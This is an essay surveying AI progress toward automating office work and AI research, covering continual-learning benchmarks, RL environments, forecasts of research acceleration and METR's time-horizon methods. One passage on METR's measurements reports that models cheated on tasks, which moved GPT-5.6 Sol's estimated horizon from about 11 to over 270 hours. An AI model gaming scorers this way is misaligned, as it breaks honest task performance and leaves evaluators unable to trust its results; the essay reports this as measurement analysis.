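Erdil and colleagues accept that full automation requires "the same kind of online learning that humans can do". They think RL in richer environments will produce this kind of learning, much as pretraining gave GPT-3 the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

For example, a model could be trained on a thousand simulated suppliers, each with its own unwritten customs. At one, "signed" might mean that both sides have signed, and at another that only the customer has. Memorising one supplier's meaning wouldn't help at the next. Asking once, recording the answer and looking it up later would work at all of them, so RL would strengthen that habit, and the model could use it at a real supplier that nobody had simulated. Patel is right that no set of simulations can contain every firm's particulars, but if the habit carries over in this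 way, the simulations only need to teach models how to find those particulars out.

An environment's score can reward learning only if the lesson and a later chance to use it fall within the same rollout. To teach what Rosa learned from the rejected invoice, the simulation would have to run for at least three simulated weeks and then present another Hallam account. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast proposed testing Mechanize's idea directly by checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once deployed, without further training.

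A different reply is that the weights may not need to change. Huang suggested to Sutton and Javed that training gives a model the skills that everyone needs, while context, the text that the model reads as it works, supplies whatever is personal. Rosa's rules about signatures and Hallam's invoices each fit in a sentence. A model could read them every morning and never forget them. Her feel for the manager's messages is harder to write down, but a model could search six months of those messages and see which ones turned out to matter. The saxophone is a poor comparison for office work, because so much of the job consists of text and explicit rules. The undone optimisation in Claude Code is a more worrying example, since the missing reason could probably have been written in the notes.

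### What models gain from memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models benefit from their own earlier work. In one of its six kinds of task, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Table and column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it helps to remember how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the model learned is no longer true.

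They ran each system with access to its earlier work and again with a fresh start on every question, then compared the two:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%. The comparison matters because a strong model can score well on every question and learn nothing along the way. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) makes the same distinction between performing better and learning better. These were the average gains for two models that the researchers paired with several kinds of memory:

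| How the system keeps its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Automatic retrieval of stored memories (Mem0) | 20.2% | – |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| A playbook that grows after each item (ACE) | 8.6% | – |
| A programming agent that condenses long histories (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |

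Experience helped all of these systems, so context and notes provide some of the benefit of learning. But even the best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Both models did worse with their own notes than with the full history, which fits Patel's complaint about summaries. GPT-5.4 did as well with retrieval as with the full history, though the full-history result has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Claude Opus 4.7, which gained 19.5% with the full history, did not learn more than the less expensive Sonnet 4.6.

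Results varied widely around these averages. The top system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, clearly learned in sales forecasting and in mapping radio channels, but hardly at all in poker, in an unfamiliar codebase or in studies of disease outbreaks. A common failure was holding on to an early wrong belief after feedback had contradicted it, as if Rosa had kept accepting half-signed contracts after Sales corrected her. When conditions changed, GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing useful, and nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

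A full history was practical because each run had only tens of items, 90 at most in the radio task. Six months of office correspondence would be much longer, so a system would probably have to condense it or retrieve parts of it. Results for those methods range from good to poor.

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conditions closer to Rosa's first week. The models were interns in 50 simulated scenarios with two to six assignments each, and had to find passwords, manuals and spoken instructions in files or get them from simulated colleagues. GLM-5 completed 45% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 35%. The researchers found the models markedly weak at seeking out missing information and learning from earlier tasks. They generate the assignments from 181 templates with random names and data, so a model can reuse a method but not an answer. Training environments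 for Mechanize's purpose would need the same property.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on work that builds on their earlier findings. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in one professional role, and a system must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The model works out which later fixes affect the team's chips, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and drafts a notice for customers. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and a submission must meet all of them. The model's weights stay fixed, but the software around it can keep notes and memories, even between tasks.

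Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best. When it could revise each failed submission once after feedback, it passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments. It passed the first assignment in 103 of the 120 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. That means it passed 66% of the second assignments it reached, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. It didn't get steadily worse as the work accumulated, but this is weak evidence of learning, because the tasks in which it got furthest may have been easier. In 17 tasks it failed the first assignment, before it had any experience of the job to forget, which supports Greenblatt.

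The software around a model made a large difference. When they could revise their work, six models averaged 28.2% with a program called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with one called OpenClaw, though the programs differ in more than memory. The chance to revise added a median of 5.3 percentage points across all 17 systems, but that gain combines the effect of feedback with the effect of a second try at the same assignment. The researchers note that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would take a matched run with memory reset before each task. The whole exam took Opus 5 about 59 hours of working time across 89 roles, so it gives little evidence of how a model would perform six months into one role.

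### Changing the weights after release

Some products already learn from use in the stronger sense that Sutton demands. The company Cursor uses data from its users to update the model behind Tab, its code-completion tool. Javed says in the interview with Sequoia Capital that Cursor pools data from thousands or millions of people and then makes one update. This teaches the model what programmers in general want, but does little to teach it the customs of a single firm.

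A firm could instead train its own copy of the model. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of the environment company Prime Intellect, recommends that companies use RL to build institutional knowledge into the model's weights. But someone then has to write environments and graders for the firm's own work, and Patel thinks the labour this takes makes people better value than models.

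It would be simpler if the model updated itself a little after every correction. Javed says that this damages what the model already knows, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the finding to experiments on small neural networks in 1989. It happens because different skills share the same weights. As a rough sketch, ignoring interactions between weights, the error on an old skill grows by

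½ × the sum, over all weights, of sensitivity × (change in the weight)²

where sensitivity is how strongly the old skill depends on that weight. Take two weights with sensitivities of 100 and 1, and suppose that a correction from Sales moves both by 0.2. The old error rises by ½ × (100 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.04) = 2.02. If the first weight moves only a hundredth as far, the rise is about 0.02, and the model can still learn the correction, more slowly, through the second weight.

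Sutton's proposed cure for forgetting is similar. Every weight would get its own step size, and the system would learn which weights to change quickly and which to leave nearly alone. He would combine this with continual backprop, a method he and his colleagues published in *Nature*, which keeps adding units with random weights so that the network doesn't lose its capacity to learn. He calls forgetting "totally curable". But Javed doesn't think one can simply apply these algorithms to an existing language model, because a model has to learn how to learn from the start of its training. He and Sutton hope to combine the methods over the next couple of years. Neither *Continual Learning Bench* nor *Continual Learning Exam* includes a system that changes its weights, so neither measures how much an office assistant would forget if it learned by changing its weights.

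Cruder methods of learning on the job might arrive before human-like ones. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied to Patel's June essay that labs could fine-tune models on data from real jobs every week, and eventually every day, until a more elegant method replaced this. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. Patel also expects gradual progress. In December 2025 he predicted that labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

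### Six months at one firm

A fair trial to decide between these views would measure whether a model's performance in one unfamiliar firm keeps rising over months of use, without new training by its developer. The firm would give two copies of the same model the same work. One copy would keep what it learned, in notes, stored history or weights it updated itself, while the other would start afresh each morning. The firm would compare them in the first week, the third month and the sixth month, change a few of its rules along the way, and regularly retest both copies on older work to check for forgetting.

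If the gap between the copies closed or stopped growing after a few days, while Rosa kept improving for half a year, Patel's objection would stand. If the gap kept widening with fixed weights, notes and context would be doing what Sutton thinks only weight changes can do. Testing Mechanize's claim requires another comparison, between models that differ only in how many environments they trained in. If the founders are right, the model with more varied training would learn how the firm works faster.

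## Views on which environments do not set the pace

Some people expect simulated workplaces to make models better at office work but doubt that the supply of these environments determines when AI takes over whole jobs. Ryan Greenblatt thinks labs have been improving their environments all along, so the gains are already part of the normal rate of progress. Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to automate AI research first and then fix its own remaining weaknesses. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect employers and institutions to change more slowly than the models.

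### Better environments as part of the trend

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt disagreed with people he had heard predict that capabilities would jump once labs obtained good RL environments. They argued that labs had put far more computing into RL but trained on poor environments. Mechanize's founders predict something similar when they write of a "GPT-3 moment". Greenblatt expected better environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, and thought labs could justify spending heavily on each one. But he believed that better environments had already driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. If so, labs need further improvements of the same kind just to stay on the trend.

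Greenblatt argues that each advance looks like a very big deal to the people working on it, but that many such advances add up to fairly steady progress, which would have slowed without them. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that massively broke the trend: deep learning at scale, which began with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and large-scale pretraining, which began with GPT-1. He puts the rate at about one a decade, though he would also accept one every seven or twenty years. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025, but not enough to count as a third such break.

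Greenblatt argues that work on environments would cause a jump in progress only if it were a much better use of resources than everything else, and he saw little public evidence for that. He is responding to the objection that labs had only just begun to take the quality of environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. He replies that the extra staff and money would have to come from other work that was nearly as useful, and that labs shift their priorities like this all the time.

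He also doubts that labs would leap ahead if they stopped botching their largest training runs. He thinks they will always botch some, because by the time they have mastered one scale they are attempting a larger one. A lab that kept failing at full scale could also train at a quarter of that scale until it had solved the problems, so he thinks the mistakes reduce effective computing power by at most a factor of four, which is worth about half a year of progress. Others pointed to a breakthrough in checking answers that was rumoured to be behind OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt guessed that it was worth less than three months of progress in programming, and noted that Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without it.

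The objection most relevant to Mechanize is that AIs will soon build their own environments, which would end the shortage of tasks. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, because models would help engineers build mediocre environments well before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that a new class of high-quality environment takes an engineer a few days to build. To build one mostly alone, a model would have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. He granted that AIs building their own environments could eventually make AI progress self-reinforcing.

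Mechanize's founders therefore predict a "GPT-3 moment" in which progress speeds up sharply, while Greenblatt expects no such acceleration. If a lab doubled its spending on environments by cutting other research, he would expect its overall pace to stay about the same.

### How the forecast has fared

Greenblatt measures progress mainly by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks it on software tasks. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He had thought the horizon could reach eight hours by then if larger RL runs worked very well,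 but OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, reached about three hours.

In his essay on environments, he forecast that if the trend continued, in three years models would complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take professionals a month. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from three-hour tasks to month-long ones takes just under six doublings, or one about every six months.

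According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is two doublings in six months, twice as many as forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He also expected models to have 50% horizons of years to decades on fairly difficult programming tasks by the end of 2026, if the results were easy to check and the work needed little originality.

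The month-long milestone arrived about two years early on work of that sort. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, also from 2026, Greenblatt writes that models often complete tasks that would take the best experts many months. They need custom software around them and a lot of computing, and they succeed by repeatedly checking whether they have finished. But at 80% reliability, he put the horizon of the best internal models at a little under two hours. He had earlier guessed that building environments alone would require a 24-hour horizon, which is about three and a half doublings away. Those doublings would take nearly a year at the pace of late 2025, or nearly two years at the pace he originally assumed.

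One commenter on the April essay doubted that RL is the main reason models do well on the longest tasks. The commenter argued that models succeed partly because the work divides easily into pieces that a huge team of people with little background knowledge could do. Rosa's job at the laboratory equipment supplier does not divide that way, because much of the difficulty is knowing how one request relates to the last fifty.

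Greenblatt was right that there would be no sudden jump in 2025, but he was too cautious about 2026. This doesn't refute his narrower claim about environments, because something else may have caused the acceleration.

### Automating AI research first

Patel still thinks that models lack the ability to learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that models can automate AI research anyway, and that this research will then give them that ability. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

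Patel's main evidence is mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high school competitions, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand something, while a lab wants a recipe that trains models more efficiently or produces smarter ones, even if nobody can say why it works. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas help a lot in finding such a recipe. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

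In his reply to objections, Patel argues that narrow skill at AI research would help automate an account administrator's work because learning algorithms are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those methods also spread to other tasks. A better learning algorithm could therefore make AI better at office work that nobody had simulated. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

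Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, raised an objection in line with the views of Mechanize's founders. She argued that somebody has to define a measure before a model can improve on it, and that most of the work is building the data and environments that define it. Patel replied that researchers already have good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he had funded with a Princeton student, Jerry Han, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter and generate text, which took no expertise in the subjects the text covered.

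This reply supports the founders' view that data matters more than design, and differs only on who has to make the data. Its evidence on that point is thin, because filtering can only select from text that already exists, and the web may not contain a good simulation of an accounts department.

Kokotajlo expects automation sooner than Patel does. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate the research process in 2027. That date is earlier, even though automating research is probably harder than automating coding. He expects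 weaknesses such as inefficient learning to "melt away relatively quickly" after that, leaving AIs that learn fast from any kind of experience.

If Kokotajlo is right, jobs will be automated in a different order, with AI researchers replaced before account administrators. Office work might change fairly little until AI researchers are replaced. Afterwards, models would gain abilities across many jobs at once, including jobs for which nobody had built an environment. They would also learn efficiently enough to make most of the founders' 10,000 years of tasks unnecessary.

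### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that this process has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

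The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

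Doubling overall progress takes more than doubling the researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from two sources:

growth in capability = growth from better algorithms + growth from more training compute

Suppose each used to contribute half, so that 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. To double the total while compute grows as before, algorithms must contribute 1.5, which is three times as much. Algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

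algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

and tripling progress with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easier discoveries are gone. The estimate is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Patel adds that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

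Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The measured acceleration therefore comes from people working with AI on tasks with clear answers. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the AI R&D capabilities of public models as increasingly hard to measure.

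Another possible cause of the acceleration is RL training. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with RL. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their rate of improvement showed a similar doubling in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training later. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers roughly fits this explanation, because the baseline would already include OpenAI's faster progress. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR treats the public figures as only part of its case, and that Anthropic's unreleased models fit an ongoing acceleration better than a single step.

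Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of nostalgebraist's account. It finds a clear acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check. *METR Time Horizons* shows how much even a temporary acceleration could matter. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then returned to doubling every seven, they would still end up about ten times as long as on the old trend.

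This weakens Greenblatt's argument somewhat, since a change in RL seems to have raised progress above its earlier rate. It is also somewhat encouraging for Mechanize, but the gains of 2024 came from training models to reason on problems with checkable answers, and more detailed office simulations may not produce similar gains. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

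The two explanations also overlap. Building RL environments is part of AI research, and AI already does some of the building at Mechanize, so METR's 80% could include AI that makes better environments. The public assessment doesn't break the figure down by stage of training. A lab could settle much of this by publishing how its models improved with new algorithms in old environments, and with old algorithms in new environments.

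### Erdil's doubts about the loop

Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that AI helps AI researchers, but disagree about how far this can go without more hardware and more data from the world. In a "software-only singularity", AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of both, and each improvement helps them find the next. This continues through many tenfold improvements before it runs out, and could produce ten years of progress in six months. In the debate, Erdil said the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this. He gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

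Cotra's arithmetic shows why the loop might stall. If ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress, and each discovery makes the next one harder, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Experiments also still need chips. Cotra nonetheless concludes that better models will speed up researchers further, and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Both Erdil and Cotra can accept that finding, because it covers only one year and the strong version needs many tenfold increases.

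AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers by leading AI agents, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and on open-ended tasks. Patel would reply that labs can make progress without the open-ended part of research. This is plausible for making training more efficient but less obvious for continual learning, because people disagree about what a good solution would look like.

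### The pace of organisations

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its transformative effects to take decades. They have since set up a research organisation called STABL with Bommasani. The three take automated AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the benefits depend on whether regulators and researchers can find faster ways to test drugs.

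*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists reasons why ordinary firms might also be slow to adopt AI. They keep their data in incompatible formats across dozens of old programs. Nobody has settled who is liable when AI makes a serious mistake, and licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what it may legally do. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, someone may have to check all of its work. Managers may prefer a person because they will take less blame for a person's error. Factory owners were similarly slow with electricity, taking more than forty years to reorganise their plants around it.

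Better training could remove some of these obstacles. Models can practise on messy records and badly connected software in a simulated workplace, and a more reliable model needs less checking. A drop-in remote worker would also spare the employer much of the reorganisation, since it would take over Rosa's tasks, accounts and colleagues as they are. However much it practised in simulation, it would still need somebody's permission to sign a contract, and the supplier would still have to decide who pays if it sends confidential prices to the wrong Hallam.

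Tawil sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and Mechanize's Matthew Barnett, who saw about a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years. The "patient", including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades. The "excited" think AI will create more work than it removes, for example because cheaper legal or medical services attract more customers. These camps don't correspond exactly to views on training. The venture capitalists among the excited expect AI to become very capable soon but don't think this will leave people without work.

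One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that new competitors can move faster than old firms. A new supplier could build its business around AI from the first day and hire no account administrators. In a working paper that Tawil cites, researchers picked early-stage startups at random for training in uses of AI, and those startups earned 1.9 times the revenue of similar firms. If such companies take customers from established ones, employment can fall even if no existing employer reorganises. The new companies would still have to deal with regulators, courts and customers who want to speak to a person.

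On the organisational view, even if a model passed every test in every simulated workplace, office employment might hardly change for years. The same model would replace people quickly in some places and slowly in others, depending on licences, liability and the state of a firm's records. Customer service would be among the first to shrink, as many who expect slow automation accept, and licensed professions among the last. Mechanize's case for training includes no such delay. If that case is complete, employers should start replacing people in a job soon after a model can do all of it, and differences between industries should mostly reflect how well developers have simulated the work.

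## Reliability and long-term plans

In April 2025, Barnett and colleagues listed five shortcomings of AI models, including unreliability and an inability to carry out long-term plans "without going off the rails". Both problems have since shrunk a great deal on well-defined software tasks, but less in everyday use. RL probably caused much of the improvement in consistency, although nobody has shown that simulated offices in particular produced it.

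### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The model's chance of completing the task is p^n. A model that is right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A model that is right 99.9% of the time completes the same task about 90% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. Making a tenth as many errors therefore allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

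It is hard to say what counts as a step in office work, so the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 to use time instead. In his model, an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, then:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

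Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, it has a probability q of completing one of length h × log₂(1/q). An AI that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours (16 × 0.32), and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours). An employer who wants to stop checking the work would care most about the 99% figure.

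In both formulas, every mistake is final, but a model that notices its mistakes can often repair them. Suppose the AI account administrator copies Hallam Instruments' old address into the database. If it reads the record back before emailing the sales team, it can correct the address. A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of its errors leaves a lasting error on only 0.1% of steps. These repairs raise its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

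Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, contrary to the assumption that they are independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of simple steps and found that they erred more often when their input included their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. One error can also undermine the work built on it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts of its models' mathematics a day after releasing them, because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Some workplace errors can't be withdrawn, such as emailing confidential prices to the wrong customer.

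### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

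log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p equals 0.5. It measures how hard a task the model can manage. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, the day before Mechanize's launch, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5, released in August, reached 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes at 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.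 METR first put that model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon therefore roughly tripled, while the length of task that models completed dependably grew by only about a third.

Progress in 2026 was faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February, and in November Kinniment and colleagues published a new measurement with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the 50% horizon has grown about 26-fold in 19 months, or doubled every four months. Earlier in the year, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the best unreleased models had an 80% horizon of a little under two hours, five or six times o3's.

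### How well a constant failure rate fits

Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon. That would be 30 minutes for o3 and 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 20 and 25 minutes. The real curve is flatter than the model implies, with success rates falling sooner on short tasks and then more slowly on long ones. The table compares the two curves for an AI with a 16-hour horizon, taking the slope of the real curve from GPT-5's measured 50% and 80% horizons.

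| Chance of success | Constant failure rate | METR's curve with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The last row extrapolates both formulas well beyond the evidence. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

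The curve is flatter partly because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. In six attempts at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, it would have passed all six on only one task in 64. A horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks a model can do at all, and random slips matter less than the 50% figure suggests. An employer who can tell which tasks the model does reliably can already depend on it for some long assignments, but running it again won't help with the ones it always fails.

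### How far to trust the horizons

The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The trend could still be biased if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, because METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks take.

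The early figures for 80% reliability are especially uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Over most of the remaining range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. All three of the 80% horizons from 2025 fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in the success rate can change the estimate a lot.

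Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR began warning in May 2026 that it could not measure longer horizons reliably. As models approached this limit, the choice of statistical method mattered more. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. How METR counted cheating had a much larger effect. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

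The November test partly addresses this problem with longer tasks, but METR has had to estimate how long people would need for them. Among the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% already relied on an expert's estimate of the time instead of a valid measurement. METR also added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

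METR's contractors are also unfamiliar with the projects their tasks come from. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says someone who already knows a project would usually need less time. If a newcomer to the laboratory equipment supplier would take two hours to sort out a disputed invoice, Rosa might do it in 20 minutes because she remembers the last one. A two-hour horizon on METR's scale would then correspond to about 20 minutes of her work.

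### The same request eight times

An employer needs a model that gets a routine request right every time it comes in. In 2024 Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra built τ-bench to test this. A model works as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, following a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the database has ended up in the right state. The researchers score repeated attempts with a measure called pass^k:

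pass^k = the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight (0.61^8), so it too was more consistent on some tasks than on others. Typical failures were passing the wrong details to a tool, breaking the shop's policy, and handling only part of a request.

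Scores on this kind of work then rose quickly. In a 2025 successor, τ²-bench, the customer also has to act, for example by changing a setting on a phone while the model gives instructions. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the benchmark's telecoms tasks, where no model had passed 49% two months earlier. GPT-5.2 reached 98.7% in December. These scores are for single attempts, but they can be used to calculate a minimum score for repeated attempts. An average of eighth powers can't be smaller than the eighth power of the average, so GPT-5.2's pass^8 must be at least 0.987^8, or about 90%.

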